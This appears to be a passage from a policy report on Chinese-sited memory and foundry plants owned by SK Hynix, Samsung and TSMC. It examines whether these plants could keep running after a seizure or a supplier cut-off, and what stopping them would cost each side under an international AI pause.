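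BIS wrote the rule because customers had lied about what their chips were for. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company. TSMC's Nanjing plant can't make 7 nm chips, so those wafers came from its other plants. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. The companies that own the four plants have contributed a great deal to Chinese AI computing, but from their factories outside China.

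A Chinese company that satisfies the rules has little reason to choose Nanjing for chips that need an advanced process. TSMC's head in China, Roger Luo, says its Chinese clients can use advanced processes across its global network, and Xiaomi already gets a 3 nm phone chip that way. If Beijing seized the plant, whoever ran it would no longer have a reason to follow the rules.

### What this means for a pause without China

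If China stayed out of a pause that began today, leaving the four plants running would add very little to its frontier training. The coalition could do more by stopping smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI estimates still goes into 80,000 of Huawei's chips this year. It could also bar TSV equipment from Wuxi, which wouldn't hurt SK Hynix as long as it makes its HBM in Korea.

A longer pause would make Wuxi more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for controlling chip production partly because only three companies make HBM. CXMT is now becoming a fourth, and from about 2028 Wuxi's wafers could let it grow faster. A coalition planning a pause of five or ten years should want a way to prevent Wuxi's conversion.

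Much smaller numbers of chips would matter if China had joined the pause. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s in an unmonitored cluster, which is equivalent to about 130 TPU v3s. TSMC's Nanjing plant could make that many TPU v3s on three wafers.

Better data could narrow most of these estimates. Toolmakers know whether they have sold TSV equipment to Wuxi, and BIS would see any request for American TSV tools in SK Hynix's yearly licence application. TSMC knows who orders 16 nm chips from Nanjing and how large the dies are. CXMT's stacking yield is the hardest figure to get because the company says little about it. If that yield rose and CXMT still couldn't make enough HBM, wafer supply would have become the limit, and the coalition would have much more reason to worry about Wuxi.

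## Whether the plants could run without foreign support

If Beijing seized SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, the new managers would have the building, the machines and most of the staff, but probably no more deliveries from abroad. The hostage and bargaining-chip views differ on how long the plant could then keep running. If it stopped within weeks, Beijing would gain little by seizing it, and the coalition could use the threat of a cut-off as leverage. If it could run for years on Chinese supplies, Beijing would have more reason to seize it and less reason to fear a cut-off.

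Nobody has yet cut off a large, mature memory plant completely. The closest cases are Fujian Jinhua and YMTC, two Chinese chipmakers that lost their American suppliers in 2018 and 2022 respectively. Fujian Jinhua stopped production within months, but YMTC is now among the world's largest makers of flash memory.

### What a running fab uses up

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and service the machines before they fail, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. For example, when the laser that supplies light to an immersion lithography machine wears out, an ASML engineer installs a new one, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Etching and deposition machines need replacement electrostatic chucks, which hold each wafer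 in place.

The plant also uses chemicals and gases continuously. China can supply many of the common ones, such as ammonia. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, is harder to replace because Japanese companies make most of the advanced grades. It also spoils within months, so a plant can't stockpile years' worth of it.

The owner contributes mostly knowledge. The plant can't run unless the recipes for its current product are on its machines, so SK Hynix couldn't easily take them all away if it left. But it could withhold new chip designs, the masks that carry their patterns, and help from its engineers in Korea when the share of working chips drops.

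| What the plants need | Main suppliers now | What China could offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Etching and deposition parts and service | American and Japanese toolmakers | Local engineers, copied parts, and new machines from AMEC and Naura |
| Immersion lithography parts and service | ASML, Cymer, Gigaphoton | Local engineers and perhaps lasers; no replacement machine at commercial scale |
| Advanced photoresist | Japanese chemical firms | Simpler grades |
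| Process know-how | The owner | Local staff, and engineers from YMTC, CXMT or SMIC |
| New designs and masks | The owner, or TSMC's customers | Chinese designs, after adapting them to the plant |
| EUV step for Wuxi | SK Hynix in Korea | No usable machine |

### Wuxi's dependence on Korea

SK Hynix originally wanted to put EUV machines in its Wuxi plant, which then made about 15% of the world's DRAM. Reuters reported in November 2021 that US officials objected, which put the plan in jeopardy (Taipei Times, 2021). SK Hynix's chief executive, Lee Seok-hee, had already raised the matter in Washington that July. Dan Hutcheson, who ran the research firm VLSIresearch, warned that once an EUV machine was in China, "the Chinese could always seize it".

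Lee told reporters a few days later that the company still had plenty of time, according to Jeong's *Lee Seok-hee, President of SK Hynix, "Time Left to Introduce EUV"*. TrendForce's *Increasing HBM Capacity to Sustain Market Share* (2024) relays a Korean report of the company's plan to work around the problem. Wuxi would partly process each wafer, send it to SK Hynix's headquarters plant in Icheon for EUV, and finish it after it came back. The company had done something similar after a fire at Wuxi in 2013.

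About 90% of Wuxi's capacity now uses the 1a process, which needs this step. If the plant runs at full capacity and each wafer makes the trip once, about 5,500 wafers travel to Korea every day and the same number return.

SK Hynix could therefore stop most of Wuxi's production by keeping the wafers in Icheon. The South Korean government could order it to do so without any help from Washington, Tokyo or The Hague. Finished output would fall over several weeks, because Wuxi could still complete the wafers that had already come back. Seoul could easily reverse the order within a few weeks, because the machines and staff would still be there and deliveries could resume.

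If Beijing carried out a threat to ban all exports from SK Hynix's Wuxi plant, it would also stop unfinished wafers from going to Korea for the EUV step. To keep the plant running, Beijing would have to ban only the finished chips, and SK Hynix might then refuse to do that step.

### What China could make at Wuxi alone

Many local engineers at Wuxi presumably still know how to make the older 1z chips, which don't need EUV. But the conversion to 1a will have changed the machines as well as the recipes, so going back to 1z would take more than restoring the old recipes.

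In 2023, SK Hynix gave more of its Wuxi plant to its older 21 nm lines and cut wafer starts by about 30%, according to Evertiq's *SK Hynix to expand Wuxi fab legacy production capacity*. The company still had its foreign suppliers then, so this shows only that the plant can handle a mix of old and new processes.

CXMT's products are a better guide to what a Chinese-run Wuxi might eventually sell. CXMT has no EUV machines either, yet it ships DDR5 for computers and fast low-power memory for phones, and TweakTown names Apple and Corsair among the brands buying its chips. It makes these chips by printing some layers in several passes on DUV machines. Wuxi might be able to do the same with CXMT's help, and China would then still have a large DRAM plant. But the extra passes would put more work on the lithography machines, which are the ones China would find hardest to maintain.

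### Fujian Jinhua after October 2018

Fujian Jinhua was building a $6 billion DRAM plant in Jinjiang with local government money. By October 2018 the company had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months away from full production of about 60,000 wafers a month. Then the US government accused it of stealing technology from Micron and barred American exports to it.

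Applied Materials' staff left the same day, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research also recalled their staff. Even ASML, which is Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second line. Naura kept shipping its machines, and Jinhua looked for others in Japan and Korea.

Jinhua also lost the people who knew the process. It had been developing its DRAM with United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, which suspended the work on 31 October. By early 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. BusinessDay reported that Jinhua was quickly running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March, about five months after the ban, which it reportedly did.

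The plant eventually reopened. In November 2022 Huawei engineers were reportedly helping to restart it and refit it for logic chips, according to Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. More recently, sunnymaxi wrote in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum, that Jinhua was mass-producing 19 nm DRAM and planned to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A forum post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, Jinhua will reach its originally planned size about seven years late. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted the company of the theft charge.

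### YMTC after October 2022

YMTC had a working factory when Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began pulling out their staff in October 2022, as TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory* reported. That December, the US government put YMTC on its trade blacklist, which made American parts and support even harder to get.

In *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022), TrendForce cut its forecast for YMTC's 2023 output, measured in storage capacity, from 60% growth to 18% growth and then to a 7% decline. It warned that YMTC might have to leave the market for modern flash memory.

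For a while that looked plausible. YMTC cancelled equipment orders in the following months, though the memory market was also weak. Communications Today reported that YMTC's second plant, which should have opened in late 2022, had no chipmaking machines when journalists visited in 2023. An industry expert cited by JW Insights said that YMTC had bought enough lithography machines before the controls and that its difficulty was getting etching tools of the kind Lam Research makes.

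YMTC responded by paying Chinese companies to develop replacement parts, including electrostatic chucks, for its Lam machines. It also looked for foreign firms outside the United States to maintain its equipment. It had recently received $7 billion from state-backed investors. A person familiar with the work told the South China Morning Post that without parts and maintenance, the share of good chips would gradually fall until the company's survival was in doubt.

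China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reports that YMTC supplied 14% of the world's flash memory in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix. Its two working fabs process 200,000 wafers a month, and Chinese suppliers provided more than half of the tools for a third fab, according to the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

YMTC's recovery is strong evidence that a mature NAND plant can survive the loss of its American suppliers. It is much weaker evidence that such a plant could survive a complete cut-off, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were still able to service their machines in Chinese fabs.

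### How the four plants differ from both

Samsung's Xi'an plant is far better equipped than Jinhua was. It has run at scale since 2014, its local staff have taken it through several generations of chips, and many of its machines are fairly new. Samsung raised its investment there by 67.5% in 2025, according to TrendForce. A plant with many similar machines can also strip some for parts to repair the rest, which Jinhua could hardly do with one pilot line. So Jinhua's five months is probably too short an estimate for Xi'an.

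YMTC's experience is probably too optimistic a guide to how Samsung's Xi'an plant would fare after a seizure, because YMTC kept its management, its research engineers and its own chip designs. Xi'an would lose the managers, research engineers and chip designs that Samsung provides. In that respect, it would be more like Jinhua after UMC's engineers went home. Nexperia's Chinese unit has kept operating without its head office, but it only packages chips.

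If Washington acted alone and Samsung stayed in charge, Xi'an would be in much the same position as YMTC has been since 2022. It would probably keep running but might struggle to improve. TrendForce reports that American equipment restrictions have already delayed Dalian's conversion to newer tools and held back yields there, without stopping production. The coalition would almost certainly need Dutch and Japanese cooperation to halt the NAND plants.

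China could probably keep some of the plants running more easily than others, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant would be the hardest. Making NAND depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, and engineers from YMTC know similar machines. TSMC's 28 nm line in Nanjing may be the easiest to run because the process is old and SMIC has made chips of that generation for years, though Nanjing's customers would still have to trust the new managers with their designs.

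KLA's halt to sales and service in October 2022 was nearly a direct test of whether the plants could run without foreign support, because it was due to cover SK Hynix's and Intel's plants as well as Chinese-owned ones, according to Evertiq. The one-year waivers prevented that test, so the episode did not show how long the plants could last.

### The estimate that machines would fail within a year

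ChinaTalk mentions a much-quoted estimate that the foreign tools in China's most advanced fabs would be "inoperable within a year" if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. It attributes the estimate only to "some experts" and gives no calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* made a similar forecast earlier about ASML's machines. ASML may still do basic maintenance in China, so nobody has tested either prediction.

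ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would suddenly stop if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew. Most of the service engineers the two companies employ in China are Chinese, and many others work for Chinese subcontractors. A fab could hire the same people directly, at higher pay. However, some specialised repairs need engineers from the Netherlands.

Parts are the bigger problem. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to replace the lasers in ASML's machines. ChinaTalk says nobody really knows how well this would work. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied China's toolmaking industry, China was still trying to make its own lasers and optics, among other components. It recommended that the United States and its allies control exports of such components as well as whole machines.

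SMIC has the longest record of running advanced lines without American support. Fortune (2024) reported that it used American machines to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had bought the machines before October 2022, and the phone went on sale ten months after the suppliers began withdrawing their staff. SMIC still runs 7 nm lines, so losing American service doesn't by itself make a fab unusable within four years.

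Losing foreign servicing does lower output. In early 2025, problems with maintenance and newly installed machines lasted more than a month and left SMIC with fewer good chips to sell. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links these problems to the American ban on servicing, which leaves SMIC's own engineers doing work they aren't formally qualified for. According to Tom's Hardware, some of SMIC's foreign machines were sitting idle by May 2026 for lack of parts and service.

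The one-year estimate is most believable for lithography. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from a state-backed Chinese start-up since September 2025. But Slashdot relays a claim that such machines still contain critical Japanese parts, and a forecast by the AI Futures Project that China won't make them on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

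Even then, a fab could keep running longer by using fewer machines at a time. Suppose a plant has 30 lithography machines, each with a new part that lasts a year in use, and can't get replacements. It could run all 30 machines for one year, 15 for two years, or 10 for three, taking parts from the idle machines. So a prediction that machines will fail within a year doesn't rule out the plant running at a third of its capacity for three years. Chinese managers might well choose this if they preferred a small supply of memory chips for several years to a large supply for one.

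### A timeline of a complete cut-off

The timeline below assumes that the US, Japanese and Dutch governments and the plants' owners all withdraw support at the same time, and that the Chinese government tries to keep the plants running.

| Time after the cut-off | What would probably happen | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First days | Toolmakers' foreign staff leave and shipments stop | Evidence: this happened at Jinhua and YMTC |
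| First weeks | Wuxi can't start the EUV step on new wafers, and up to 90% of its output dries up | Evidence for the dependence; judgement about how fast output falls |
| Two to six months | Imported chemicals run short, and lines slow or stop where China has no substitute | Evidence from Jinhua, which was much smaller; judgement for the four plants |
| Six to twelve months | Yields fall, machines stand idle, and managers strip some for parts | Partial evidence from SMIC, which still had Dutch and Japanese support |
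| Around one year | Lithography machines start to fail in numbers | Judgement: no fab has gone through this |
| One to three years | The NAND plants and Nanjing run at reduced output; Wuxi makes older DRAM, if anything | Judgement |
| After three years | Chinese tools and parts restore some production | Partial evidence from YMTC and Jinhua; judgement about lithography |

The stage from two to six months may matter most, because it would show whether Beijing had prepared. Jinhua had no warning, but if the coalition spent a year publicly negotiating a pause, Beijing could stockpile chemicals and parts and line up engineers from YMTC and CXMT. Samsung and SK Hynix might also stockpile for their own protection, and whoever seized the plants would get those stocks too.

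An early shutdown could also do lasting damage. Fabs run day and night partly because restarting is slow, and idle machines need cleaning and recalibration before they make good chips again. If the coalition wanted to keep the option of restoring supplies, it would do better to begin with the EUV step at Wuxi than with a general withdrawal.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful number would be how many weeks' supply of parts and chemicals each plant keeps in store, listed separately for lithography, etching and photoresist. An average would be misleading, because a plant stops when it runs out of the scarcest item. The owners know these figures, and BIS can estimate some of them from the yearly licence applications, since a plant that asks for many more spare parts than it used the year before is probably building a reserve.

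The share of Chinese machines in each plant also matters, particularly if it is rising. Samsung and SK Hynix haven't published how many AMEC etching machines, if any, they use in production. If the share at Samsung's Xi'an plant approached that at YMTC's third fab, an American cut-off would lose much of its effect on the Samsung plant. Chinese etching machines wouldn't reduce the plant's need for ASML, however.

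An assessment of Wuxi would have to establish whether the plant still has the masks, recipes and machines it used to make 1z chips. SK Hynix could move any remaining 1z masks to Korea now at little cost and without affecting current production. That would make it harder for new managers to return to the older process.

A US order affecting Hua Hong, a large Shanghai foundry, may soon provide better evidence than any estimate. BTW Media reports that Washington has ordered Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to halt certain shipments to the company. The order covers one fab that is running and another under construction. If the running fab maintains its output for a year while the new one stalls, that would match what happened to YMTC in 2023. The coalition should then expect American measures alone to prevent production in the empty building at Dalian but not on the line next door.

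## Who would lose more if the plants stopped

If Beijing shut SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, or the coalition stopped supplying it, memory prices would rise for buyers inside and outside China. Neither side gains much by threatening to stop the plant unless the other would lose more. The hostage view assumes that South Korea and its allies would lose more, and the bargaining-chip view assumes that China would.

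### How much of the world's memory the plants make

Multiplying a plant's share of its owner's output by the owner's share of the world market gives roughly the share of world supply that would be lost if the plant stopped.

| Plant | Share of owner's output | Owner's world share, third quarter of 2026 | Plant's share of world supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi'an | 30–40% of NAND | 24% | 7.2–9.6% |
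| Dalian | 35–40% of NAND | 21% | 7.4–8.4% |
| Wuxi | 30–40% of DRAM | 28.7% | 8.6–11.5% |

The plant shares come from TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2* (2026) and SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026), except for the upper figure for Xi'an, which comes from Kwon. Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) gives world NAND shares by the amount of storage shipped. By that measure, Xi'an and Dalian together make 15–18% of the world's flash memory, slightly less than the earlier estimate based on revenue.

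The Wuxi figure is less reliable because the DRAM share in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) is a share of revenue. SK Hynix's revenue includes HBM, which Wuxi doesn't make and which sells for much more per gigabyte, so the calculation overstates Wuxi's share of world supply. But HBM also uses more silicon per gigabyte, so Wuxi probably makes a larger share of the company's gigabytes than of its wafers. The two errors partly cancel, and a tenth of world supply is a fair guess.

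The world used to depend on these plants more. In December 2021 the two Xi'an fabs had 15.3% of the world's NAND capacity, according to TrendForce's DRAMeXchange division. That figure counts wafers rather than storage, so the comparison is loose. Wang (2013), in *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*, put Wuxi at almost a sixth of world DRAM, using the same kind of calculation as the table.

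TSMC's Nanjing plant is too small to matter much to world supply. Some carmakers would have trouble replacing its chips quickly, but TSMC could probably move many of the orders to Taiwan, where it developed the same processes.

### The Wuxi fire of September 2013

A fire broke out in the Wuxi cleanroom on 4 September 2013. Kuo (2013) reported in *SK Hynix’s Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January* that production stopped for a month and that world DRAM supply fell by 10% in one month. The stoppage may not have been total, since Chai wrote in *Global 4Q13 DRAM capacity to reduce 5.7%* that SK Hynix restarted part of a damaged line after three days.

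The plant normally processed 130,000 wafers a month. It processed 30,000 in October and 70,000 in November, and its target for December was 100,000. SK Hynix therefore lost about 190,000 wafers in those three months. If the plant stopped completely for the rest of September, the total would be about 300,000, or a little over two months' output.

Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose by more than 30% in under two weeks, according to DIGITIMES. Contract prices had risen by nearly 20% by December, although analysts had expected them to fall that autumn. Kuo expected the price of a 4-gigabyte module to drop from $33 to between $22 and $24 during 2014, once the plant had recovered.

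SK Hynix recovered from the fire about as fast as a company could. It sent hundreds of experts, took machines from a Korean fab and switched some of its Korean NAND capacity to DRAM. Suppliers agreed to install new machines in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Even so, Kuo didn't expect normal output until early March, six months after the fire. The company's operating profit fell 33% in the fourth quarter, but it still earned 785 billion won, according to *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014).

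A 20% price rise is twice the percentage of supply lost in the worst month, and about three and a half times the 5.7% fall in world capacity that Chai estimated for the fourth quarter. By these crude ratios, losing Wuxi today would raise DRAM prices by roughly 20% to 40%.

An estimate based on one fire is weak, and conditions have changed since. In 2013 buyers knew the plant would reopen, and SK Hynix had Korean lines it could switch. It now has little spare cleanroom space, and DRAM is already scarce. Those differences suggest a bigger price rise. But PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay for memory, as Evertiq notes, so some would cut their orders instead. Long-term contracts with price ceilings also cover nearly half of the DRAM that buyers order, so buyers without such contracts would bear most of the increase.

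### The Xi'an lockdown of 2021–22

The Xi'an authorities imposed tough travel restrictions on 23 December 2021 to contain a Covid outbreak. Samsung cut production six days later but didn't disclose by how much, according to Asia Economy's *Prolonged Lockdown in Xi'an... Will Memory Chip Prices Rebound Sooner?* The main difficulty was scheduling shifts with too few staff. Yeh (2021) reported in *Xi’an Lockdown Update, Samsung to Adjust NAND Flash Production Manpower* that the local government expected a return to normal within one or two weeks.

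Samsung's NAND plant coped with the lockdown, though it took somewhat longer. TrendForce found that the lockdown had not noticeably affected production and would probably have little effect on contract prices, according to a note carried by TechPowerUp. The firm had already kept its forecast that NAND prices would fall 10–15% in early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung NAND Plant Enters Emergency Mode After Covid Outbreak*.

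This was a much milder test than the fire. Samsung still controlled the plant, its suppliers were still willing to deliver, and city officials wanted production to continue, though they might not in a dispute over a pause. TrendForce (2021) reported that the fabs had enough materials for several months of normal production. If Samsung keeps similar stocks now, buyers might not feel a cut-off at Xi'an until well after it began.

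### The owners' losses

At 2026 prices, lost sales would cost the owners more than written-off buildings and machines. *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026) reports third-quarter NAND sales of $28 billion for Samsung and $17.7 billion for SK Hynix. If output from their Chinese plants sells at each company's average price, Samsung's Xi'an plant accounts for $8–11 billion a quarter and SK Hynix's Dalian plant for $6–7 billion. At that rate, Xi'an brings in as much in two or three quarters as Samsung has invested in all its Chinese sites, about $21 billion.

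The same calculation for Wuxi gives $17–22 billion a quarter, which is too high because HBM inflates the average. All these figures also reflect an extraordinary boom. Choi reports that world NAND revenue rose around 400% from the year before, while the industry shipped only 14% more storage. In all of 2025, Samsung's Chinese chip subsidiary had revenue of only about $6 billion.

The owners would recover some of their losses through higher prices for the chips they make elsewhere. This would help Samsung far more than SK Hynix, because Samsung makes no DRAM in China and sold $72.8 billion of it in the third quarter. If Wuxi's closure raised DRAM prices by 20%, but price ceilings blocked the increase on half of Samsung's sales, Samsung would still earn about $7 billion more a quarter. That is close to the low estimate of what it would lose at Xi'an.

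SK Hynix would lose two plants and have fewer chips left to sell at the higher price. 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, reports that the company told investors in October that existing contracts and deals under discussion covered practically all its DRAM and HBM output to 2029. Without Wuxi, it would be unable to supply some of those customers. Samsung and SK Hynix might therefore give Seoul quite different advice. Micron would gain too, as DRAMeXchange expected it to after the fire.

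### Dearer memory in coalition states

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. At those shares, a 20% increase in all memory prices would add about 9% to the cost of the same purchases in 2026 and 14% in 2027. The 14% figure is probably too high, because TrendForce has cut its expectations for the memory market since making the forecast in August.

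More expensive data centres would be a smaller problem than usual for a coalition enforcing a pause, because it would already be restraining the companies that build them. More expensive phones and laptops would be harder to defend. TrendForce expects manufacturers to put less storage in each device in 2027 to limit price increases, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026).

### China's losses

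The plants employ many Chinese workers and pay tax in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing, but detailed figures are hard to find. At China's standard 25% corporate rate, Samsung's Chinese chip subsidiary would owe about 370 billion won ($260 million) on its 2025 profit, or less if it gets a tax break. Xi'an's government would notice losing its share of that tax, but Beijing would be very unlikely to give up frontier AI to protect it.

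Memory supply matters more to Beijing. Samsung and SK Hynix supplied half the NAND China bought in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures cited by Kwon. If the Chinese plants stopped, the companies could ship more NAND from Korea, but only by diverting it from other customers, and the coalition might forbid that. China also assembles electronics for the rest of the world, so a shortage would hurt its exports as well as its consumers.

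How much China loses depends heavily on who stops the plants and how. If Beijing banned exports from Wuxi but let the plant run, buyers elsewhere would lose a tenth of their DRAM while Chinese buyers might pay less, unless SK Hynix responded by withholding the EUV step. If the coalition cut off Xi'an, China would lose some memory, but Samsung would lose the factory and its revenue.

A seizure or an export ban would also damage China's standing with investors, while a coalition cut-off might make foreign companies worry more about relying on American parts.

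The coalition's side would lose more money in most versions of a stoppage, chiefly because its companies own the plants. A coalition threat to shut them is therefore fairly weak. Beijing's threat isn't correspondingly strong, though, because South Korea might accept the loss if it considered the pause important enough.

### YMTC, CXMT and the memory market in 2027

China can replace more of the plants' output each year. Omdia put YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market at 28% in 2025 and 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%.

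YMTC is also growing abroad. It shipped 16% of the world's flash storage in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Since the whole market grew by 14%, YMTC's output must have risen by about half. It now ships roughly as much as the Xi'an and Dalian plants combined, and if it kept growing at that rate, it could add that much again in about two years.

That projection is generous because a coalition enforcing a pause would probably restrict YMTC's foreign machines. YMTC also sells mostly outside the server market, so it ranks only fifth by revenue and would find it harder to replace Solidigm's data-centre drives than ordinary phone storage. But Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, describes YMTC's product mix as more advanced than SK Hynix's in number of layers.

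CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Its share of revenue was 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year before but down from 10% in the second quarter, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). That makes it about as big as Wuxi. Its gross margin of almost 90% means it can afford to grow, but its customers have reportedly booked its capacity through 2027, so it couldn't replace Wuxi's output next year without supplying them less than they booked.

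The market outlook also differs between the two kinds of memory. TrendForce expects a NAND surplus in 2027, with world output growing by 25–30% and contract prices starting to fall in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). If the Xi'an and Dalian plants kept their present share of that output and then stopped, the world would still have 2–11% more NAND than in 2026. Prices would be higher than if the plants had kept running, but buyers could manage. A sudden stop would still leave some buyers short, because suppliers have already promised about half of their 2027 capacity under long-term contracts.

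DRAM will probably stay scarce. Samsung expects the memory shortage to last through 2028, and 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint as saying that the main new fabs won't start production until that year. A stoppage at Wuxi would therefore hurt the coalition most in 2027. Both sides are already becoming better able to bear a stoppage at the NAND plants, which weakens any threat that relies on those plants.

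### Whether a pause would reduce the demand for memory

None of these forecasts accounts for an AI pause, so its effect on demand can only be inferred. A pause that only limited training might not reduce demand much, because the market reports attribute a good deal of the recent demand to running AI models rather than training them. AI agents store and reuse earlier calculations, which takes flash storage, and they need more ordinary server processors, which use DRAM. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centres used to have four graphics processors for each ordinary processor and now have two.

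A pause that also capped the production of AI chips, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, should cut demand much further. This has already happened on a small scale in China, where cloud companies reduced their drive orders for 2027 partly because they couldn't get enough graphics processors, though 권 also mentions high inventories and slow returns on AI. North American companies quickly bought the DRAM that Chinese firms gave up, but a pause that covered them too would leave fewer buyers.

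A cap on AI chips would also free some of the Korean capacity that now makes HBM. SK Hynix could convert part of it to ordinary DRAM and replace some of Wuxi's output, much as it switched NAND lines after the fire. The conversion would take months, so if the coalition expected to lose Wuxi, it would do better to cap AI chips first.
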